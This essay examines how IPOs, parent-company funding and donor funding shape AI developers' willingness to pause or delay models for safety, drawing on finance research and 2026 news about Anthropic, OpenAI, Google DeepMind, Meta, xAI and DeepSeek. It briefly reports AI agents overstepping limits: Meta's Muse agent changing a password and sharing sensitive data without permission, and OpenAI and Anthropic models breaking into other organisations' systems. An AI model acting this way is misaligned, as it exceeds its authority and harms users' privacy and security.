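Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, two months after OpenAI ruled out a listing that year. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public, and anyone can then trade them on an exchange. The sale can raise enough cash to fund a very long pause. But the share price can then fall within minutes of bad news, and the company has many new owners who can sue if it misled them.

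### What changes at a listing

Quarterly reporting makes it harder for a listed AI developer to delay a model briefly, especially near the end of a quarter. Listed American companies publish their results every three months, and analysts forecast them beforehand. Suppose analysts expect a developer to report $10 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in June, but it holds back a model from May to July to fix a dangerous flaw, which moves $1 billion of sales into the next quarter. The developer loses very little revenue over the year, but it misses the June forecast by 10%, and its share price may fall by more than the delay justifies if investors suspect a deeper problem. A private developer could explain the delay to its main investors in confidence, but American rules generally forbid a listed one to give selected investors important news before everyone else.

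A lower share price makes it more expensive to pay staff and buy other companies with shares. A developer that has promised its researchers $1 billion in shares must issue 10 million shares at $100 each, or 12.5 million at $80. Buying a start-up with shares would also take 25% more of them. The shares that researchers already hold would be worth a fifth less, so a competitor could spend less to hire them away. A private developer's share price changes mainly when it sells shares, so a pause that begins and ends between two funding rounds may never affect the price.

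Employees and early investors usually can't sell all their shares on the first day. They agree with the banks running the sale to hold them for a set period, often 180 days, called a lock-up. If Anthropic's holders accepted that term, they could sell from mid-May 2027. A pause soon after the listing would cost them little, since they can't sell yet and the price has months to recover. A pause in the last week of the lock-up would hurt them far more, much as Altman's dismissal did just before OpenAI's 2023 tender offer. Once staff can sell at many times, a temporary fall in the share price matters less to them.

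While a company is selling its shares, securities rules limit how it may promote them outside the prospectus, the document that describes the business and its risks. In June, Anthropic announced its confidential filing in a short notice that gave no price or number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its filing at least 15 days before its executives start presenting the shares to investors. In October, Anthropic declined to answer a Los Angeles Times columnist's questions about the filing, citing the quiet period.

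A developer that paused in these weeks would find it harder to explain why, and it might have to amend the prospectus and postpone the sale. But executives can still discuss policy fairly freely. In September, while Anthropic's draft prospectus was still confidential, Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for slower frontier development.

After the listing, shareholders can sue as a group if the company says something important that is false or misleading. This risk should make a developer more careful about calling a model safe when its own tests suggest otherwise. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove firm promises from safety policies, because shareholders could cite a broken promise to pause in a lawsuit.

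New capital makes a pause easier. Under the earlier estimates that assume rising computing payments, the November share sales extended the time Anthropic could survive without revenue from 1.2 years to 2.1. A listed company can also sell more shares quickly, though it might get a poor price just after a pause. Some of its new owners are unlikely to sell in response to a pause, because funds that track a stock index hold whatever is in the index. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

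### Evidence from other listed companies

Companies often choose to list just after their best ideas have paid off, so their research might have declined afterwards even if they had stayed private. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) studied American companies that filed for a listing between 1985 and 2003. About 1,500 listed, and more than 300 withdrew and stayed private. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after they filed. Because such a fall has little to do with any one company's research, Bernstein could use it to separate the effect of listing from the reasons companies list.

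The companies that went public kept producing about as many patents, but later patents cited them roughly 40% less than they would have if the companies had stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, so they had partly changed how they innovated rather than simply becoming worse at it.

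Safety research might suffer in the same way, since much of it is exploratory and brings in no sales. A developer can replace lost product research by buying a promising start-up, but it can't easily buy a team that knows how the developer's own models misbehave. The comparison is loose because Bernstein counted patents and citations, while a safety team's most useful result may be a decision not to release something. The decline was smaller where the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. Anthropic's founders have similarly secure positions, so the effect would probably be weaker there.

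Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. The listed companies also increased investment less when their opportunities improved, particularly in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. This is consistent with managers giving up good investments to protect the next quarter's profit.

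If that applied to AI, a listing could slow a developer's spending on chips and training, which someone worried about the pace of AI might welcome, but it could also lead the developer to cut safety research. The finding is disputed, however. Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms*, used American tax returns, which cover a more representative set of companies. They found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research and development, and that companies shifted their investment towards research after listing. Private companies may be free of impatient shareholders, but they find it harder to pay for risky projects.

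In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) combined injury records from individual American workplaces with analysts' forecasts of the owners' earnings. Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The companies that met or just beat it had also given their employees heavier workloads and cut spending that managers can easily postpone. The gap in injury and illness rates was smaller where unions were strong and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more.

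A late rush of orders could perhaps explain both the extra injuries and the narrowly met forecasts, but companies that comfortably beat their forecasts presumably had plenty of orders too, and their workers got hurt less often. A more serious limitation is that all these companies were listed, so the study shows what may happen when managers are close to a public target, not that private companies are safer. A private developer trying to reach a sales figure before its next funding round might compromise safety in the same way.

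An AI developer slightly short of its earnings forecast could cut spending by shortening a test or using less computing to monitor its models. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice these cuts, whereas workplace injuries at least appear in official records.

### OpenAI waits and Anthropic lists

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed draft prospectuses confidentially in June 2026. Such a filing doesn't commit a company to going public, and in its notice Anthropic said only that the filing gave it "the option to go public". On 12 September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". While OpenAI was still private, he wanted to work out what safety and alignment would require and how industry and governments could cooperate.

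Altman's explanation fits the way a listing works. OpenAI was still investigating what its agents had done over the summer, so it would have had to describe their behaviour in a prospectus while its understanding of it was still changing. It would also have had to defend each later pause to public shareholders. Falling share prices may have contributed too. An index of chip makers' shares dropped 29% between late June and late July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, though the market's fall in October and November came after the September decision. OpenAI may also have wanted to see how investors received Anthropic before listing its own shares, a motive that Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* attributes to it.

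OpenAI raised much less new cash because it waited to go public. It raised $15 billion from private investors in November, while Anthropic raised nearly eight times as much that month. OpenAI avoided quarterly reporting, but private investors can still refuse to fund its next round.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total. About $2 billion of this went to the founders rather than the company, because they sold 23.6 million of the shares. They kept more than 98% of their holdings, so the sale did little to reduce their personal interest in the share price. Within two days the banks used an option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic, bringing the total to $93.5 billion.

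Anthropic sold a further $26 billion of shares privately alongside its public offering. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) lists Google, Microsoft and the chip makers AMD and Nvidia among the buyers, with Nvidia taking $10 billion. Several of these companies sell computing to Anthropic or make the chips it uses. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they would lose business if it cut its chip orders.

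Anthropic could have waited too. It had more than $130 billion before the sale, and a few days before it Amodei told JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon that the company was "not super fussed" about the exact date. He also repeated advice he had received: "Never let your company be worth a single dollar more than it's really worth." This is good advice for a developer that may need to slow down. The Korea Times put Anthropic's valuation at about forty times the previous twelve months' sales. Investors who pay that much are counting on years of rapid growth, so even a moderate delay could lower the price a lot.

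On the first day of trading, Amodei said that Anthropic wouldn't let business or political pressure set the pace of its development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that he also told CNBC that Anthropic was like a driver who is used to going 60 miles an hour, gets a car that can do 200, and chooses to drive it at 90 while learning to do so safely. That driver is still going 50% faster than before. Amodei was promising to give up some of the speed that new technology makes possible, which is a much smaller commitment than stopping or slowing down.

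### What the prospectus says about safety

Anthropic told investors that its governance might cost them money. The founders' control could lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to a Reuters report on the September draft, in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Anthropic also warns in the filing that safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. If dangerous abilities appear only after release, Anthropic might need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

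Anthropic had already incurred one such cost. In February, it refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of lasting damage to the company's reputation and of customers who may delay or cancel purchases. Investors could therefore see before buying that Anthropic had accepted a commercial loss over how a customer would use its models.

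Other parts of the filing give investors reasons to expect frequent model releases. Hindustan Times quotes a passage that describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. Many customers switch to each new model as it appears but would otherwise have kept using the old one, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose 80% of its sales if it stopped releasing models for six months. But those customers might leave if a competitor released something much better in the meantime.

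thezvi argues that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs to reduce it. Besides being unwilling to slow down alone, Anthropic has, in his reading, a main business plan of having AI do more and more of the work of building better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the accompanying warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

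Amodei's public statements are compatible with the prospectus, but they give a different impression. Anthropic can delay one model, restrict another and still release several a year. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing the frontier, and another model six days later. But stopping all frontier training for a year while rivals continued would contradict the plan it described to investors.

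The prospectus is a better guide to management's plans than an interview, in which a chief executive can speak loosely. A company that sold $93.5 billion of shares while secretly planning a long halt would be inviting an enormous lawsuit, so the prospectus is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had no plan in November for a long unilateral pause. It is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a test revealed an unforeseen danger.

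The length of the warnings is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes safety. They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that talk of existential risk used to have few consequences for Anthropic, but that the company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. Anthropic does face that liability, but shareholders usually sue over risks that a company left out, so a long list is also the cautious choice for its lawyers. Investors would have learned more from a figure for safety spending. Hindustan Times notes that the draft didn't give one, although Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of the computing for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

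### How a warning helps with a later pause

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement, which contains the prospectus, included a false statement or left out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Their damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price.

Suppose Anthropic withdraws its most profitable model next spring and its shares fall to $63. Investors who bought the 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 have lost $20 a share, so they could claim at most about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce this by showing that other news caused part of the fall. But to win anything, shareholders must first show that the prospectus misled them about something important, and it had warned that the company might have to withdraw models at significant expense. Without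 that warning, they could argue that Anthropic had presented its revenue as more secure than it was.

If shareholders accuse the directors of neglecting their interests, the board can cite the same warning, along with the company's public benefit status, to argue that everyone who bought shares knew the company might sacrifice profit for safety.

A warning gives a company little legal protection if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court in California allowed part of a shareholder lawsuit against Facebook to proceed. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data without saying that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. If Anthropic's managers had known on 18 November that they would have to withdraw a particular model in December, the general warning would probably not have protected them.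 A developer that finds a serious danger shortly before a listing therefore has a legal reason to disclose it or postpone the sale.

These disclosures also lower the legal risk of releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic warned investors that its models might cause catastrophic harm, so shareholders who lost money after such a disaster would find it harder to claim they hadn't known. The victims could still sue, and Nolan quotes Anthropic's admission in the filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the damage. But by reducing the risk of shareholder lawsuits, the prospectus gives management more freedom to choose either caution or speed.

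### How investors have reacted

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offering price and closed their first day at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*. They fell by about 10% the next day. On 24 November they dropped below the $83 offering price, according to Dina's (2026) *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*.

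A safety decision doesn't seem to have caused the fall. The Korea Times attributes the second day's drop to doubts about the returns on AI spending, political obstacles to building data centres, and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. AMD's shares fell by more than 8% that day and Nvidia's by about 6%. Neither The Korea Times nor Mint mentions a pause, a withdrawn model or a shareholder lawsuit. But when the shares trade below $83, people who bought in the offering have losses they could try to recover, so Anthropic's lawyers have more reason to worry about what the prospectus says.

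Better evidence comes from before the listing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. At the time, the company was valued at around $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to list (Fortune, 2026). Seven weeks later, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Extremely fast revenue growth probably explains most of the increase, but withholding its most powerful model clearly hadn't deterred investors. It may even have attracted some, because having a model too dangerous to release suggests that a developer is ahead. A developer gets no such benefit from withdrawing a model its customers rely on or from stopping training of the next one.

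Investors reacted very differently when the largest developers talked about slowing down together. According to Hindustan Times, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September, after Amodei's essay, because traders feared that slower development would mean fewer chip orders. Prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not cut investment, although enthusiasm for Meta's new AI assistant also helped. Investors may therefore tolerate slower releases as long as developers keep buying chips, and Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay for most of its computing anyway.

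## Laboratories paid for by a parent company

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are each funded by a parent company that earns most of its money from advertising. They don't sell shares or negotiate loans themselves, and the parent's executives can change their budgets at any time. Such a laboratory can survive a delay that would ruin a start-up, as long as the parent agrees to it.

Suppose a laboratory costs $10 billion a year to run and wants to hold back a model for six months, which would lose it $1 billion in sales. A start-up with $10 billion in cash and no other revenue would spend half of its cash while waiting. A parent that earns $100 billion a year from advertising would lose 1% of a year's profit. But if a rival's chatbot is drawing people away from the parent's search engine, each month without the new model might also cost $1 billion in advertising. The delay would then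 cost the parent $7 billion, and headquarters might refuse it even though the company could afford it.

### How headquarters divides the money

*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) models a headquarters with limited money and several projects competing for it. A bank can refuse to lend to a project, but headquarters controls all the projects and can take money from one to give to another. Stein called this "winner-picking". In his model, winner-picking can make the company more valuable even if headquarters can't raise any more money.

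A parent company can move resources to whichever division it expects to use them best, a practice called winner-picking. This makes a pause less expensive for the parent but riskier for the laboratory. The parent can quickly move idle chips to its cloud customers, so it loses much less than a developer that rents its chips. But the cloud division may come to depend on those chips, and the laboratory may not get them back when it wants to resume. The head of the laboratory therefore has a reason to keep using them.

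Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, described companies that spend too much on weak divisions and too little on others because headquarters placates the weak divisions' managers when they lobby for bigger budgets. A well-connected laboratory head might keep a full budget through a long pause by lobbying in the same way.

A laboratory's budget can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. Shin and Stulz found that investment by a diversified company's smallest division was tied to the cash flow of the company's other divisions. The economist Owen Lamont found a similar link in oil companies, which cut investment in their non-oil businesses after oil prices collapsed in 1986. A bad year for advertising might similarly force a laboratory whose parent sells advertising to cut its safety research.

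Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, measured how being taken over by a larger company affects a company's research. He compared companies acquired in friendly mergers with others whose mergers had fallen through for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the 1987 stock-market crash. He measured the novelty of a company's research by how often later patents cited its patents. After a merger with a company in a different line of business, the novelty of the acquired company's research fell by about 60% relative to the comparison group. Mergers between companies in the same line of business had no such effect.

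Departures don't explain much of the decline, because inventors left both groups at similar rates. Those who stayed did less influential work. Seru argues that executives avoid funding novel research because they can't easily judge it and know that researchers who fear losing their budgets have a reason to exaggerate its promise. The head of an AI laboratory who asks for a six-month safety delay could face the same distrust, since executives might suspect that the model is not very good.

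The results are less discouraging for a laboratory whose work is close to its parent's business. Koh, Wang and You (2020) also found that acquired companies became less innovative, but that conglomerates as a whole got more innovation from their research than single-business companies, especially when their divisions used related technology. According to the abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter*, conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their divisions control their own research budgets. Both studies are about innovation, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

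### Google DeepMind's search for independence

Google bought DeepMind, then a four-year-old London laboratory, in 2014. The price was $400 million, according to Sifted journalist Tim Smith. DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military use. Google never named the board's members. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that another agreement would put any AGI that DeepMind built under an ethics board's control. Like OpenAI's original exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence, such an agreement wouldn't cover a dangerous system that fell short of AGI.

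Google was a patient funder. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Alphabet, Google's parent, forgave £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Smith writes that DeepMind ran largely independently for years and was free to do research with no obvious product. It used that freedom to build AlphaGo, which beat champion Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

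DeepMind's founders wanted legal protection for this independence. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that they sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that they also proposed a partial spin-out. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

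OpenAI also needed the consent of a funder, Microsoft, to change its legal form, but it could offer shares and a longer licence in return. Alphabet already owned DeepMind, so DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to stay.

Google was cautious about releasing chatbots until a competitor threatened search, its main business. It demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't release it to the public. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, reportedly told staff that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. But Google had also declared a "code red" over the threat to search. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and in March Google launched a chatbot called Bard.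 Google had plenty of cash throughout, so a shortage of money can't explain the change. Search profits had let Google wait, but it had a reason to hurry once ChatGPT put those profits at risk.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis ran the combined unit, which gave him authority over Google's most important models and responsibility for products that Google urgently needed.

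### The weapons pledge and the change of leadership

In February 2025, Google removed its public commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the commitment in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a defence contract. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining Google's new principles, so headquarters didn't simply impose the change on an unwilling laboratory. But the condition that DeepMind's founders reportedly set in 2014 evidently gave the laboratory's staff no way to stop the change.

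In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team, resigned. London staff tried to form a union, but Google declined to recognise it voluntarily. OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave and OpenAI had no other business to rely on.

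The Pentagon deal doesn't show that having a parent company makes a developer more willing to do military work. OpenAI, which raises money from private investors, signed a similar deal, and so did xAI. Anthropic, whose investors included Google, was the exception.

Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google didn't attribute the change to delayed models, but Pichai told staff in a memo, "We have to accelerate all this work". A laboratory head who reports to the person responsible for Google's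 search and cloud sales will probably find it harder to insist on a delay that hurts those sales.

### Why Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro

In May 2026, Google promised to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google might have shelved the model, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google hadn't confirmed this, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the model was still in testing. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted on 3 September that the model still hadn't appeared.

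Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the delay to weak coding performance. That is quite different from OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though the two decisions look a little alike. Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June, found the improvement disappointing and restarted training. Staff also blamed overlapping coding projects and layers of people with a say in the model, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*.

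Safety testing may account for part of the delay to the next Gemini model. 24 Канал's *Наступна модель Gemini затримається через проблеми з кодом* reports that Google said it was working with the American government on testing models. But none of these accounts names a safety problem as the cause, so the delay shouldn't count as a safety decision.

The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro shows how long a parent company can wait. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on 16 July, but Google kept selling advertising and releasing smaller models. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that leading on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it. A start-up that depended on Gemini 3.5 Pro might have had to release it as it was.

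Google may have fallen behind on coding agents partly because of its main business. A DeepMind employee told Axios, in *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), that Google hadn't prioritised them because it was racing to defend search from ChatGPT. Once it had fallen behind, it moved researchers' time and computing towards coding. Fortune reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin joined the effort and told staff that better coding was a step towards self-improving AI. This is the kind of reallocation Stein described, and it moved the laboratory towards a capability that worries many safety researchers.

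### Meta's control over its own pace

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but holds about 61% of its votes, so other shareholders can't outvote him on a delay or a release. They still have some influence. In 2022 Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. He kept his job and continued the project, but Meta laid off 11,000 people that November.

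Meta's spending on AI is large even for a company of its size. It planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. Its operations produced about $116 billion in cash in 2025. A developer that spends this much will find it hard to treat AI as a research project that can wait, even if one person controls enough votes to make that decision.

Meta's income also affected its policy on open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't withdraw it if someone later finds a dangerous use for it. In a 2024 letter defending open models, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI wasn't Meta's business model. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because advertising paid for them.

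In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the leading model it unveiled in April 2026. Safety is a reasonable explanation for the change, since publishing weights can't be undone. But Meta was also starting to plan for revenue from AI, which gave it a commercial reason to stop giving its best models away. Both were reasons to withhold the weights, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

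### The delay and release of Muse

Meta's clearest safety delay involved Muse, an AI agent that runs on the Muse Spark model and can send emails, make purchases and book travel. Meta had planned to release Muse in April 2026 but postponed it to improve security, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. In tests with staff, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to fraudulent shopping sites.

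In August an agent that competed with Meta's Muse began to spread quickly. It came from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* cites three unnamed people who knew about a meeting that month, in which Zuckerberg said Muse was ready despite the risks. Two of them said that his senior AI executives knew about recent safety problems, including a case in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that Instinct's success had prompted the decision.

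Meta's executives said Muse had met their minimum requirements by then, and several months of work presumably made it safer. But in the week of the launch, staff were still reporting that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts about more failures. One employee received bank balances that weren't his. Another got a reminder about a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she hadn't knowingly given Muse access to it. By then people had downloaded the agent more than 10 million times.

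If the account of the meeting is right, Muse is good evidence that competition can shorten a delay even when a developer has plenty of cash. Instinct later raised $1 billion, which is tiny compared with Meta's budget. Meta could easily have afforded another six months of testing, and no investor had the votes to overrule Zuckerberg. Money may still have mattered, because Muse was central to Meta's plan to earn billions of dollars from AI.

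A week after the launch, Zuckerberg presented the delay as an example of how developers should behave. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) summarises his argument that each laboratory can set its own pace, since people won't use agents that ignore their wishes and companies face large legal costs if a model causes harm. The argument works reasonably well for an agent that annoys its own users, but less well for a model that helps its user attack someone else, because that user may be satisfied with it. Legal costs also can't fully deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for.

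### xAI and DeepSeek

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. In 2025 CNBC reported that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Outside investors were funding xAI at the time, so a parent company didn't cause the change.

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled both companies, so the merger hardly changed who could order a pause, but it gave xAI access to the money from SpaceX's June listing. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic that it could have used to train more powerful versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, which shows that a parent can hold back its own laboratory for purely commercial reasons.

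xAI's best-known restriction of a product came just before the merger. In January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, and xAI limited the image tool after regulators in several countries intervened. That episode says more about regulation than about who was paying xAI's bills.

DeepSeek's original funder was High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng had co-founded before he started the laboratory. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money. In 2025, according to press reports, DeepSeek delayed the successor to its R1 model because Liang wasn't satisfied with the new model's performance and training on Huawei's chips had gone badly. Like Google, it could wait for a better model without outside shareholders demanding a launch.

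By late 2026 DeepSeek was no longer funded only by its founder. Liang put his own money into its first outside round, which should help him resist pressure for quick sales, but he now has shareholders who may eventually want to sell their stakes.

### Parent-funded and independent developers in 2026

On the public record, parent-funded laboratories paused less for safety in 2026 than independent ones did. OpenAI interrupted training twice and shelved a model, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training. No comparable halt at Google, Meta or xAI is publicly known. Meta did postpone the agent, but it kept developing models and unveiled Muse Spark the same month.

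Funding may have little to do with this difference. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave both companies an urgent reason to stop. Google's strongest released model trailed theirs on Hill-Smith's index, so Google may have had less reason to stop. The public record would look the same whether a laboratory fell behind through caution or by accident.

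Google and Meta both had enough cash to wait, yet Google launched Bard soon after ChatGPT appeared, and Meta reportedly released Muse because a small competitor was growing. This suggests that giving a developer more money, or freeing it from funding rounds, won't remove the pressure to release early. But there are only a few such cases, and Google and Meta are advertising companies protecting large businesses. A parent company might behave differently if AI didn't threaten its main business.

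Employees' pay can also discourage a parent-funded laboratory from slowing down, though for a different reason than at an independent one. Staff at Google and Meta can sell their vested shares on an exchange without waiting for a tender offer, so a short safety delay is less likely to disrupt a planned sale. However, a DeepMind employee told Nolan that colleagues were "hopping over to pre-IPO labs", where shares might make them rich. In one week in June, Google lost a leader of Gemini to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. A parent-funded laboratory that slowed down might lose more people to developers that were about to go public.

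Outsiders also know much less about decisions inside a parent company. Alphabet's accounts combine the cost of developing its general AI models with other corporate expenses, so investors can't see what a pause at DeepMind would cost. If DeepMind stopped a training run for two weeks, Alphabet's profits would probably change too little to require an announcement. Google may therefore have paused work in 2026 without disclosing it, or its executives may have refused a pause the laboratory wanted. The account of the Muse meeting became public only because people who knew about it spoke to a reporter without permission.

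## Laboratories paid for by donors

A laboratory funded by donations has no shareholders and usually no paying customers, so it can cancel a model without losing revenue. But it can't raise money by selling shares, and it has to persuade its donors to give again whenever their grants run out.

### How a gift limits the laboratory that receives it

Suppose a research institute spends $20 million a year, $12 million of it from one donor who decides every December whether to renew. The institute also has $10 million in reserve, enough to cover the loss of that donor for ten months. But if other donors gave $6 million of the reserve for a project on medical AI, the institute can't spend that part on anything else, and the remaining $4 million lasts only four months. Its managers will therefore hesitate to drop a project that the large donor likes.

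Charity law imposes further limits, even if donors negotiate none. An American charity can't pay profits to its founders or donors, and it must use its assets for its charitable purpose. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public use. Directors may need approval from a court or a state attorney general to change the charity's purpose.

Nobody can own part of a charity, so a charity can't sell investors a share of its future success. A start-up with a promising model can raise $1 billion from investors who hope to get $10 billion back, but a charity has to find donors who will give that much with no financial return. This limits how much computing it can buy and makes it very hard to train frontier models.

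Withholding a model is much easier. In February 2019, weeks before it announced its first investors, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. It released the full version that November. OpenAI lost no sales from the delay, since it wasn't selling anything. A donor-funded laboratory may find it harder to withhold a model if its donors gave money to support open research.

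Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) sets out resource dependence theory, a general account of this kind of influence. Outsiders gain power over an organisation by controlling something it needs, and they have more power when they can freely decide who gets it and few others can supply it. On this theory, one donor who provides 60% of a budget has far more influence than sixty donors who provide 1% each. Organisations try to protect themselves by finding more suppliers or by giving an important one a seat on the board, and OpenAI did both as a charity.

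### OpenAI's pledges and its income

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with backers including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI said they had committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Altman and Greg Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce a larger sum and offered to cover whatever others didn't give, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued the company.

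The charity received much less than $1 billion. The figures below come from its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |

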